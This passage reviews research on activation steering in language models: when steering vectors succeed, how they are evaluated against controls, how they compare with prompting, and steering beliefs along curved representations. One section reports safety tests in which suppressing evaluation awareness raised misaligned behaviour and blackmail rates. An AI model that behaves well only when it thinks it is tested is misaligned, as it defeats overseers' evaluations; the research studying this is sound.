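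*Predictable Steering* tested d′ on a newer model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, and found that it identified the best layer for steering on five multiple-choice datasets. Where d′ was high, an activation's position along the line also predicted whether steering would succeed on that example. However, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, cite a study by Bas and Novak in which separation did not consistently track steering success. Separation may help predict steering success for some kinds of behaviour but not others.

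### Seven prompts, seven vectors

Better training prompts might produce better vectors. Braun tried seven types of prompt that combined three elements: an answer letter at the end, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in very different directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86.

The seven vectors' effects were much more alike. All had a positive average effect, from 0.58 to 1.30, and between 29% and 43% of inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. A dataset that was hard to steer with one type of prompt was usually hard to steer with the others. Braun infers that steering fails mainly because of how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data can't fix this.

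The same experiment shows that high directional agreement isn't enough for reliable steering. With instructions in the prompts, the differences agreed so well that a vector from ten pairs was nearly identical to one from hundreds. But the instruction-only vectors still left 29% of inputs anti-steerable, compared with 33% for the original recipe, and their average effect was smaller (0.91 instead of 1.30). The instruction probably raises agreement without making the vector match the behaviour better, because it appears in every positive prompt and all the differences share whatever it adds to the activations.

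The different vectors for a behaviour did not always fail on the same inputs. Across individual inputs, the correlation between the effects of two prompt types was sometimes low or even negative.

### Does disagreement mean that the behaviour is non-linear?

Braun concludes that contrastive activation addition fails when a fixed vector is too simple for the behaviour, which the model may represent non-linearly. A circular representation, like the one found for weekdays, would also make the activation differences between contrasting prompts point in different directions. But at least three other explanations fit the same measurements.

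The first is a weak signal, which can lower the cosine similarity even when the behaviour has a fixed direction. The two prompts in a pair differ in their answer letter as well as in the behaviour. Suppose the first number in each difference stands for the behaviour and the second for the letter. If the matching answer is "A" in half the pairs and "B" in the other half, the differences might be (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average, (1, 0), contains only the behaviour, but its cosine similarity to each difference is 0.45. If the behaviour contributes 0.4 instead of 1, the similarity falls to 0.20, close to the figure for the six least steerable datasets.

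A weak signal could also explain the anti-steerable inputs. If the answer letters "A" and "B" don't cancel completely when the differences are averaged, the leftover part of the vector pushes every input towards the same letter, which is the wrong one for about half of them. Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind even with balanced training data. Braun treats them as one case of a more general problem, in which the differences being averaged point in different directions. Researchers could test how much of the anti-steerability these biases explain by reporting the effect separately for questions where "A" matches the behaviour and questions where "B" does.

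Wrong labels are another possible explanation. Suppose every difference should be (1, 0), but 30% of the pairs have their labels reversed. The average is then (0.4, 0), which still points the right way, but directional agreement drops from 1 to 0.4. If 30% of the test labels are also reversed, a vector that works perfectly will seem to push those 30% of questions the wrong way. Changing the prompt wouldn't help, because all seven prompt types use the same questions and labels.

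Finally, a dataset might mix several behaviours. Narcissism is among the nine least steerable, and questions about it could cover both vanity and a lack of concern for others. If vanity has the direction (2, 0) and lack of concern has (0, 2), their average is (1, 1), the compromise vector from the earlier example. Each behaviour would be linear, and steering each with its own vector would work better.

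Braun and colleagues acknowledge in the shorter paper that the training data could be at fault, and Braun concedes in the thesis that its evidence is correlational. The thesis also reports that other linear classifiers separated the two sets of activations almost perfectly, even for the least steerable behaviours. This is weak evidence for a linear encoding, because Braun trained and scored the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, which they could probably have separated even if the labels had been random.

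To help decide between these explanations, researchers could correct the labels, or group the differences by direction and compute a vector for each group. If steering then became reliable, the problem would be mostly in the data. A non-linear encoding would be more plausible if clean data on a single behaviour still gave poor results and a vector that changed with the input worked much better.

### Overlapping concepts

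Gao and colleagues suggest that steering can be unreliable even if every concept has a fixed direction. In their account, the directions overlap because of superposition, so a vector for one concept also affects others.

For each input, Gao and colleagues compare the activations for the original prompt and for the same prompt plus an instruction to express the concept. The difference between the two is the ideal steering direction for that input, or its *central axis*. A vector averaged over many inputs will usually deviate from this axis. They summarise the deviation in a plane at right angles to the axis. In some parts of the plane, called *sensitive sectors*, the deviation helps the concept to appear, while elsewhere it delays or suppresses the concept. They call this account the "cylindrical representation hypothesis", after the axis, the plane and the sectors.

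They argue that one can't locate the sensitive sectors from the axis alone. Suppose a model has two dimensions and three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If two activations differ by (1, 1), that difference could come from equal amounts of the first two concepts or from the third alone. These mixtures can respond differently to the same deviation, even though they produce the same difference.

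The experiments covered 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues gradually removed the part of a steering vector that deviated from each input's axis. The target concept then appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. The deviation can therefore make steering stronger as well as less stable, so it isn't simply an error to remove.

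Pairs of inputs for the same concept that had similar axes did not need similar steering strengths before the concept appeared (the correlation was −0.034). This agrees with the paper's theory, but it would also happen if the measured strengths were noisy, for instance because the language model that judged the outputs made mistakes.

For individual inputs, the experiments measured how well the model produced the target text as the vector varied within a plane. The regions where steering worked better or worse stayed in roughly the same place as its strength increased. Such regions are unsurprising, because almost any smooth measure of success improves in some directions and worsens in others. The experiments can't directly test the stronger claim that overlapping concepts create these regions, because the true concept directions are unknown.

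*Look Before You Steer* provides some indirect support from sparse autoencoders. How closely other features' directions surrounded a feature's own partly predicted how much steering it needed. The rank correlation was up to 0.55 in absolute value, but only about 0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The hypothesis is compatible with Braun's correlations, which concern whole datasets. In a talk on *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) described aggregate trends as reliable and single-sample outcomes as unreliable. But the results of *Predictable Steering* suggest that an outcome that can't be predicted from one measurement may still be predictable from another. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* that success depends heavily on the prompt, the concept, the model and the steering settings, so a predictor based only on the vector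 leaves out a lot of relevant information.

### Variation between models

Braun expects the findings from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, to carry over to other models and to similar methods such as function vectors. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) give a reason for caution in *Steering off Course*. They tested function vectors, which are added to an activation, and the related task vectors, which replace it. The tests covered 11 tasks, including finding antonyms, naming capital cities and translating words, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights.

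The methods worked well on some models, but several model families showed no improvement or got worse, even though the researchers searched every layer and, for function vectors, tried many steering strengths. A demonstration on one or two models is therefore weak evidence that a steering method works in general.

This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that the same behaviours were hard to steer in both of their models. A method might work better on one model than on another even if the same behaviours are easiest to steer in both. The studies also used different methods, since function vectors and task vectors don't come from pairs of opposite answers, as Tan and colleagues' steering vectors do.

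### Predicting the right layer from the output matrix

Steering can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test that needs no trained probe. The model's output matrix normally turns the final layer's activations into a score for each token. The test applies this matrix to the activations at earlier layers and measures the share of prompts for which the correct next token already scores highest.

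In Gemma-2-2B, this share was zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of task in the main analysis, including arithmetic and capital cities, then rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering followed a similar pattern, and rank correlations between the two across layers ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. But both increase with depth, and after Billa controlled for this, the overall correlation was about 0.5. In a demonstration, a vector at the recommended layer changed the model's answer from "London" to "Paris", while the same kind of vector at the middle layer had no effect.

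Billa also used the measure to predict which concepts would respond to steering at all. In each of five models, the best score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each. In Llama-8B, steering towards a continent raised the probability of the target token by 0.77, while the typical change for concepts related to odd and even numbers was below 0.01.

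These correlations are higher than Braun's, but they come from prompts matched to have the same number of answers and similar wording. Across less uniform sets, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. A researcher who wants to steer honesty or narcissism won't usually have prompts matched this closely.

The success of the measure is also less surprising than it looks. In the late layers, relatively little computation remains, so adding a vector *v* has roughly this effect on the token scores:

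scores(h + v) ≈ scores(h) + scores(v)

If the output matrix gives *v* a high score for "Paris", adding *v* makes "Paris" more likely almost directly. The test therefore works best when steering comes close to writing the next token into the activation. It is less informative when steering changes an earlier concept that later layers would use to work out an answer.

Billa calls a concept non-linearly encoded when a small neural network can recover the answer but the output matrix can't. For capital cities in Gemma-2-2B, the network was always right and the output matrix was right 28% of the time. But the output matrix is only one linear map, and the concept might lie along a direction that it doesn't use. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a single direction can distinguish odd from even numbers in models about the size of Billa's, so failing to steer that property doesn't necessarily mean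 it has no direction.

Behaviours that take more than one token to express may need a different test. Billa found that a difference-of-means vector for refusing requests worked at the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where it separated the two sets of activations almost perfectly. Researchers who always chose late layers because the output matrix can decode the answer there could miss such a vector.

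## How steering interventions are evaluated

Whether a steering vector seems to work depends on what researchers measure and what they compare the vector with. A vector can make an answer more likely without changing which answer the model gives, and a random vector can sometimes produce part of the same effect. Even a large and specific effect doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction to represent the concept.

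### Four outcome measures

The simplest measure is the model's preference between fixed answers. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), for instance, reports the average probability that Gemma-2-9B-IT assigns to the answer that matches a behaviour, with and without steering. The measure is precise and doesn't require anyone to judge the output. But a change in probability may not change which answer the model prefers. If there are two answers and steering raises the probability of the matching one from 10% to 40%, the model still prefers the other.

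Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, found this problem with vectors meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. They tested three models on 1,024 new items based on factual claims. In Qwen3-14B, the vector widened the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 0.37 in the intended direction, but accuracy did not reliably improve in any of the three models.

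Forced-choice questions can also be too narrow to show what a vector does. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user asserts a wrong answer and one in which the user is right. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations, the vector raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong, which would have counted as success if the study had used only those prompts. In three of the four, it lowered the correct answer's score when the user was right, so the vector may have made the model more contrarian rather than more truthful.

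Free-text replies are closer to how people use a model, but someone has to score them. Three human raters scored the models' replies to mistaken users. Steering raised the share of replies that stated the correct fact by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but by only 2 points in Qwen3-14B, which had done better on the forced-choice tests.

Most studies use another language model to judge the outputs. The judge in SteerCheck had an F1 score of 0.56 against the human ratings (1 is perfect agreement), below the minimum of 0.80 that Luo and colleagues had required. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that the judge gave a concept score of zero to several texts that matched the requested concept.

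Strong steering can also garble the text, so many studies score fluency. A high fluency score means little by itself, because a vector that does nothing leaves the text perfectly fluent. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a large benchmark of steering methods, therefore have the judge give three scores of 0, 1 or 2. These cover whether the text contains the concept, whether it responds to the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

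overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If the score for the concept, instruction-following or fluency is zero, the overall score is zero. A fluent text that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction gets 0, although the mean of its three scores is 1.33. An overall zero could mean either that the vector had no effect or that it ruined the answer, so the three separate scores are worth reporting too.

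The last measure is steering's effect on unrelated abilities. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* describes a "sweet spot" of strengths, from −5 to 5, where steering with 29 different features did not significantly affect accuracy on medical questions or on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. In AxBench, raising the strength steadily lowered the instruction score for every steering method. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that short interventions, sometimes on a single token, often kept much of the control and preserved general abilities better than longer ones. A stable exam score is only partial reassurance, because a multiple-choice test would miss damage that builds up over a long answer.

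### Choosing the layer and strength

A researcher who tries many strengths and reports the best result will usually find an improvement, even if the vector only changes answers at random. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and is right half the time. Luck alone typically moves its score by about five percentage points. If 14 different strengths gave independent results, the best would average between 58% and 59%. Neighbouring strengths tend to give similar results, which reduces the bias, but searching over layers as well increases it.

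Choosing a steering strength, like choosing a probe's layer, requires a separate set of prompts for the final test. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose among 14 strengths and another five for the final score. With so few instructions to choose by, they must sometimes have picked a poor strength. This puts steering at a slight disadvantage against prompting, which has no strength to choose.

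If a researcher tunes the strength of the real vector but not that of the random control vectors, the real vector has an unfair advantage. Luo and colleagues avoid this by choosing every vector's strength on neutral prompts, without looking at the behaviour being studied.

### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What a larger effect from the steering vector shows | What could still explain it |
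|---|---|---|
| No steering | Adding the vector changes the output | Any disturbance of that size might do the same |
| Random vector of equal size | The direction matters | Many other directions might work nearly as well |
| Vector built the same way with randomised signs | The consistent difference between positive and negative prompts matters | A confound might vary with the labels |
| Plain prompt | Steering controls the model better than asking does | The model may follow that particular instruction poorly |

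Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees. Luo and colleagues therefore match vectors by their effect on unrelated, neutral prompts rather than by length, the usual measure of "equal size". They measure this effect with the KL divergence, which is zero when steering leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged and grows as the steered probabilities move away from the originals. Every vector in their main experiment produced a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on these prompts.

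The control with randomised signs starts from the same pairs of prompts as the steering vector. A coin flip then decides whether to reverse each pair's activation difference *d* before averaging:

control vector = (±d₁ ± d₂ ± … ± dₙ) / n

The control keeps the prompts, the layer and the method of construction, but breaks the consistent link with the label.

### The SteerCheck results

In their main experiment, Luo and colleagues used contrastive activation addition on Qwen3-14B and measured the effect on 128 questions about sycophancy. They compared the steering vector with three kinds of controls, 320 of each: the two kinds in the table above and random vectors drawn from the eight directions along which the activations varied most. The steering vector widened the score gap by 4.23 on average.

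| Controls | 95th percentile of their effects | Controls that did at least as well as the steering vector | Controls with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in all directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Same construction, random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

The ordinary random vectors had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the steering vector's. Researchers who compared the steering vector only with no steering would have attributed this part of its effect to the concept. The steering vector clearly outperformed both kinds of random vector (adjusted p = 0.009). Against the vectors with random signs, p was 0.016, above the threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance.

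This last result is weaker evidence against the steering vector than it appears, because many of those controls point in nearly the same direction as the vector. Suppose every pair of prompts gave exactly the same difference, (1, 0). Each control would be a positive or negative multiple of (1, 0), regardless of the coin flips. After rescaling, about half the controls would be identical to the steering vector, so *p* would be about 0.5 and the vector would fail the test even though its training pairs were perfectly consistent.

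Real pairs agree less than this, but all four controls that matched the steering vector's effect had cosine similarities to it above 0.80. Luo and colleagues conclude that the test can't separate the steering vector from unrelated directions as cleanly as its name suggests, though they don't consider it invalid. They recommend publishing the similarities along with the *p*-value. The problem is probably worst for behaviours whose training pairs agree closely, which are often the ones that respond best to steering.

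The 960 controls also show how much the exact direction matters.

| Average cosine similarity to the steering vector | Average effect, as a share of the steering vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The direction matters, since reversing the steering vector gave an effect of −3.90. But vectors about 73 degrees away from it (a cosine similarity of 0.30) still had almost three quarters of its effect. This supports the conclusion that a broad region of directions around the steering vector reduces sycophancy in the test. It gives little reason to single out the steering vector within that region. The table pools three kinds of control from one layer of one model, so the exact percentages may not hold in other settings.

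SteerCheck's full test also requires the vector to beat the controls on the questions where it works worst. The anti-sycophancy vector failed this against all three kinds of control, as one might expect from how much steering varies between inputs. But a vector for switching from English to French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a vector for less toxic text passed only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Slightly relaxing the test's statistical assumptions turned all three passes into failures.

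The number of controls also limits how small *p* can be. With 100 controls of each kind, the lowest possible *p* after correcting for three comparisons would be 3/101, or about 0.03, so no vector could have met the 0.01 threshold. The steering test on types of reasoning, which used 20 random directions, had the same weakness.

### Steering a model's awareness of being tested

Developers now use steering in safety tests, where how a result should be interpreted can depend on the choice of control. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an experiment prompted by the worry that the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's researchers had found that features related to evaluations became more active in the later stages of training. The researchers used steering to suppress these representations, then repeated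 both "honeypot" scenarios, which tempt the model to misbehave, and longer audits over several turns.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a misaligned behaviour rate of 0% without steering and 8% after subtracting the vector for evaluation awareness. The model may behave worse when it no longer believes it is being tested, which is the natural interpretation, but steering could also have directly weakened the model's good behaviour or simply disturbed it.

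According to gentic.news, a replication on GLM-5, an open-weight model, found that a control vector about shelf placement changed the model's blackmail rate as much as the vector about evaluations did. If so, the change in GLM-5 is not evidence about evaluation awareness in particular. The rise to 8% in Claude supports the natural interpretation only to the extent that it exceeds the effect of unrelated vectors of similar strength.

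### Prompting against steering

AxBench tests whether steering controls a model better than simply prompting it. Wu and colleagues used 500 short concept descriptions for each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they generated 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. They then tested whether the steered model could work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions.

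Prompting, the rival method, puts a request before the user's instruction. In an example from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the added text asks for references to programming constructs and data structures, and the user asks how to make a cake.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. The table gives averages over the layers and models.

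| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Classifier on word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer the model. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but one of the worst steering vectors, so a direction that detects a concept well can be almost useless for steering the model toward it. The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counts words does almost as well.

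Later work has narrowed the gap between steering and prompting but has not clearly closed it. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering could match or beat prompting at the broadest level of description but fell well behind at more specific levels. On Gemma-2-9B, the overall scores were 3.10 for prompting, 2.56 for a trained vector, 1.98 for a difference-of-means vector and 0.81 for no steering.

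A method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) varies steering strength from token to token to imitate the effect of a prompt. It compared well with prompting on AxBench, but prompting did better on IFEval, which contains more complex instructions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) beat the difference of means on AxBench by 0.36 to 0.47 points, but prompting was still the strongest method in that comparison.

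Sparse-autoencoder features scored low partly because they were poorly chosen. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected features by their effect on the model's output and nearly tripled the score. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features by comparing their activity with the tags on Stack Exchange posts. On several of the site's forums, the relabelled features' steering scores came close to Wu and colleagues' score for LoRA. This comparison favours the features, because the LoRA score came from a different list of concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests the new concepts were easier.

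Comparing steering with prompting is mainly useful to people who need to control a model, and it tells us little about what the model represents. As Jørgensen and Hansen point out, developers train these models to follow instructions, whereas steering is a kind of controlled damage. A vector could match a direction that the model uses constantly and still be less effective than a prompt at changing the model's behavior.

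### Can behaviour single out one steering vector?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no behavioural test could show that a given vector is *the* direction for a concept. For small changes, the effect of steering on the model's token scores is roughly

scores(h + αv) ≈ scores(h) + αJv

where *J* is a matrix that records how much each score changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. Suppose some other vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

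J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and the two vectors *v* and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect. If the scores depend only on the first two of three numbers, for example, then (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) steer the model identically, although they are 79 degrees apart. There are infinitely many such vectors, and collecting more outputs can't tell them apart.

The algebra is correct, but it requires a v₀ that has no effect on any prompt. *J* has a row for every token in the vocabulary, far more rows than columns, so an exact v₀ may not exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that one exists in practice, because activations from 200 prompts varied along only 57 to 139 dimensions out of thousands. But 200 activations can't span more than 200 dimensions in any model. The measurement also shows where activations vary, not which changes have no effect in the later layers, and they concede that they haven't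 verified the link between the two.

They also tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with vectors for five traits such as politeness and truthfulness. For each trait, they added a random vector at right angles to *v* and had classifiers score the model's text. They compared the scores using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean *d* was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

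This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the added vectors had a length of one. If *v* is ten times as long, adding one of them changes its direction by only six degrees. The model may also respond to a vector at right angles to *v*. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added vectors as long as *v* and measured how far the scores for the next token moved. In Qwen, the scores moved 85% to 105% as far as they had when *v* was first added, and in Llama 54% to 84%. The model's output had therefore changed a good deal, even if the trait had not. Venkatesh and Kurapath compare the extra change to turbulence in a steady wind. That may be right, but if so, the two vectors are equivalent only in how they affect the trait, not the whole output.

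Their most striking example compares two sentiment vectors in Llama. One was a difference of means, and the other was the direction along which the activations varied most. The vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, an angle of about 123 degrees, but steering with each produced texts with similar sentiment scores (d = 0.19).

Comparing the texts produced with two steering vectors also requires a condition without steering, because two vectors that do nothing would produce similar texts too. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, and their plots of trait scores include a steering strength of zero, but they give no effect size for any trait relative to no steering. The changes in token scores show that *v* affected the output, but not that it made the text more polite or positive.

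One reason to doubt the second vector is that its sign is arbitrary: it is the direction of greatest variation, and the mathematics doesn't determine which end is positive. If the vector had a strong effect on sentiment, reversing it should reverse the effect, as it did in SteerCheck. But for all five traits in both models, the second vector gave roughly the same scores as the first (d was at most 0.25 in either direction). Such similar scores are what one would expect if neither vector had much effect, but they would be quite a coincidence if the second vectors were effective and nobody had chosen their signs to match.

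SteerCheck is better evidence for the general conclusion because its steering vector had a large effect, and vectors 46 degrees away had 91% of that effect. Researchers therefore can't identify a single vector from behaviour alone. They can still rule out many vectors this way, and they may have other reasons to prefer one, such as how it was computed from the activations.

### Do steering vectors match known features?

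One such reason would be a match between the steering vector and a feature that another method had found independently. Sparse autoencoders, which Engels and colleagues used in their search for circles, learn their dictionary of directions without any labels. They work in two steps:

z = f(hA + a)

ĥ = zD + c

The first step turns the activation *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, nearly all of them zero. The second adds up the rows of *D*, weighted by *z*, to reconstruct the activation as ĥ. Training adjusts *A*, *D* and the constants *a* and *c* to make the reconstruction accurate with few non-zero numbers in *z*. Each row of *D* is a direction, called a feature, which researchers usually label by looking at the texts in which it is active.

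In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026), Shukla tested whether steering vectors for 950 concepts recover the matching sparse-autoencoder features, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. Shukla broke each vector down into these features and checked whether the one for the intended concept was among the top 20. It was for at most 0.4% of concepts, or about four of the 950. Picking 20 features at random from the dictionary of 16,000 would succeed for about one. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

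Some vectors resembled features in the dictionary, but mostly features for formatting and syntax. The vectors that changed behaviour most came from gradient training, which adjusts a vector step by step to improve its effect. These vectors were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts, so a strong effect on the output is poor evidence that a vector matches the labelled feature.

Sparse-autoencoder features aren't ground truth, so a mismatch with them doesn't show that the steering vectors fail to match what the model represents. Wu and colleagues note that no true set of features exists to check the autoencoder's features against. Jørgensen and Hansen add that the autoencoder's set of features may be incomplete. A model could also spread one concept over several features.

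The labels are a more specific problem because AxBench takes its concepts from automatically generated descriptions of features. According to Wu and colleagues, these descriptions tend to cover single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. A feature with the wrong label would count as a failure in Shukla's test even if the steering vector captured the concept perfectly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* also found that few features both respond to a concept in the input and promote it in the output. Gradient training optimizes a vector to promote the concept, so there is little reason to expect it to find a feature whose label describes the texts that activate it.

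A match in Shukla's test would not have shown what the features do either. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) stresses that even a perfect match between two directions is only a correlation, and that an intervention is needed to show a feature's effect. The test would be more informative if it used only features that produce the labelled concept when researchers steer with them. If steering vectors still failed to recover those features, wrong labels could no longer explain the failure.

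## Reading and steering a model's beliefs and priors

Many of the steering experiments so far tried to turn a behaviour on or off, but beliefs come in degrees, so a researcher may want to move one partway. In this research, a belief is a probability implied by the model's output, such as the chance that the next number in a list is above 600. Two studies, which share three authors, disagree about what happens when a researcher adds a vector to change a belief. In the first, the vector distorted the belief, because the activations for different beliefs lie along a curve. In the second, the vector changed the belief by a predictable amount, as if it had changed the model's prior.

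### Inferring a distribution from a list of numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2, a small language model, lists of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve), such as "533, 460, 689, 432, 501". With a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, about two thirds of the numbers fall between 400 and 600. Llama 3.2 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could directly compare its probabilities for the next number with the distribution they had used.

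At first the model gives all the numbers similar probabilities. After about 100 numbers, its predictions closely match the true distribution. Because 100 numbers are too few to trace a smooth bell curve, Sarfati and colleagues infer that the model has a prior in favour of normal distributions. But they also cite work by Liu and colleagues, who found that language models estimate a distribution roughly by placing a bump on each number they have seen and adding up the bumps. If the bumps are wide enough, this method also produces something like a bell curve without such a prior.

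The researchers then changed the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean adapted quickly, while the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. An ideal Bayesian observer who assumed that one fixed distribution had produced the whole list would adapt far more slowly, and would still put the mean at about 392 after 300 numbers from the new distribution. The model doesn't behave like this observer, but a Bayesian observer who allowed for sudden changes could also adapt quickly. When the list alternated between the two means in ten blocks of 1,000 numbers, the model adapted faster at the later switches, as one would expect if it had learned that switches happen.

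To see how the model encodes these beliefs, Sarfati and colleagues took activations at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. They first fixed the standard deviation at 100 and averaged the activations for each mean from 300 to 700, in steps of 50. They then fixed the mean at 500 and did the same for standard deviations from 20 to 200. The averages formed two smooth curves, roughly at right angles. Both curves lie on a curved surface where each point represents one combination of mean and standard deviation.

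The researchers tried to predict the rest of this surface by adding a step along one curve to a step along the other, but the predicted points did not match the real averages. The curve for the mean therefore seems to change with the spread, so a curve measured at one spread may not work at another.

### Linear field probes

To read the mean from the activations, Sarfati and colleagues trained nine linear probes together, one for each mean μ:

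score(μ) = w(μ) · h

The μ with the highest score is the prediction. On held-out activations, accuracy rose from 0.87 at layer 0 to 0.99 at layer 15, compared with 0.11 for guessing.

These probes form a *linear field probe*, a family of linear probes whose weights change smoothly with the quantity they read. Probes for neighbouring means have similar weight vectors, and the researchers could estimate the vector for a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400. Probes for cats, dogs and raccoons would not form such a family, because there are no intermediate values between those categories.

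For example, suppose the activations for different means lie on a circle of radius 1, with a mean of 300 at (1, 0), a mean of 700 a quarter turn away at (0, 1), and the other means on the arc between them. If each probe in the family uses the coordinates of its own point as weights, its score for an activation is the cosine of the angle between that point and the activation. The score is largest when the two coincide, so the highest-scoring probe always identifies the right mean. A set of linear probes can therefore read a position on a curve.

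The circle also shows why one probe may not work everywhere. Near (1, 0), the arc runs straight up, so a probe that separates 300 from 350 relies mostly on the second coordinate. Near (0, 1), the arc runs sideways and the second coordinate hardly changes.

Sarfati and colleagues tested this by training a probe to tell 300 from 350 and applying it to 350 and 400, then to 400 and 450, and so on. Accuracy fell as the values moved further away, which they take as a sign of curvature. But accuracy would also fall on a straight line if the probe's threshold stayed fixed. A threshold at 325 puts both 400 and 450 on the high side, so the probe would be right half the time. AUROC would be a better measure because it ignores the threshold and would stay high on a straight line. The shape of the average activations is stronger evidence of curvature than this transfer test.

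### Steering along a line or a curve

Sarfati and colleagues next tried to steer the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. The usual method is to add half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300:

h' = h + 0.5 × (average for 700 − average for 300)

When this moved the predicted mean to 500, the predicted distribution was much too wide. When the researchers instead moved the activation along the curve through the averages, the mean changed and the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

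The midpoint between the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the circle is (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle, only 0.71 from the centre. The point halfway along the arc is (0.71, 0.71), which is still 1 from the centre. If the model's later layers used the angle as the mean and the distance from the centre as a measure of certainty, the straight step to the midpoint would produce the right mean with too little certainty. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the straight step had a similar effect.

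The comparison gives the curve an advantage because the curve passes through the measured average for a mean of 500. Steering to that point therefore nearly copies the model's ordinary activation for the target, which should work whatever the geometry. A harder test would draw the curve without the averages around 500 and check whether the predictions still had the right spread.

Sarfati and colleagues also steered by adding the difference between the probe vectors for 700 and 300, but this again made the distribution too wide. They then used the whole family of probes to adjust the direction during steering. This preserved the spread as the mean moved from 300 to 500, but not all the way to 700.

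An independent researcher repeated the study on the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and found the same curved surfaces and the same difference between straight and curved steering. Neighbouring probe vectors were again similar. But estimates of a vector from its neighbours were less accurate than the paper reports, even with the original code.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, extended the comparison to weekdays, months, letters and ages. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points in turn, taken either along the curve or along the straight line between two answers.

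Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. In some tasks, unrelated words received more probability near the midpoint than any single answer. The table shows how much the outputs differed from those the model produces without steering, summed over each path, so lower is better.

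| Task | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to normal. Both paths start and end at the same activations, so the whole difference comes from the points in between. A researcher who only wants to turn "Monday" into "Thursday" could use either path.

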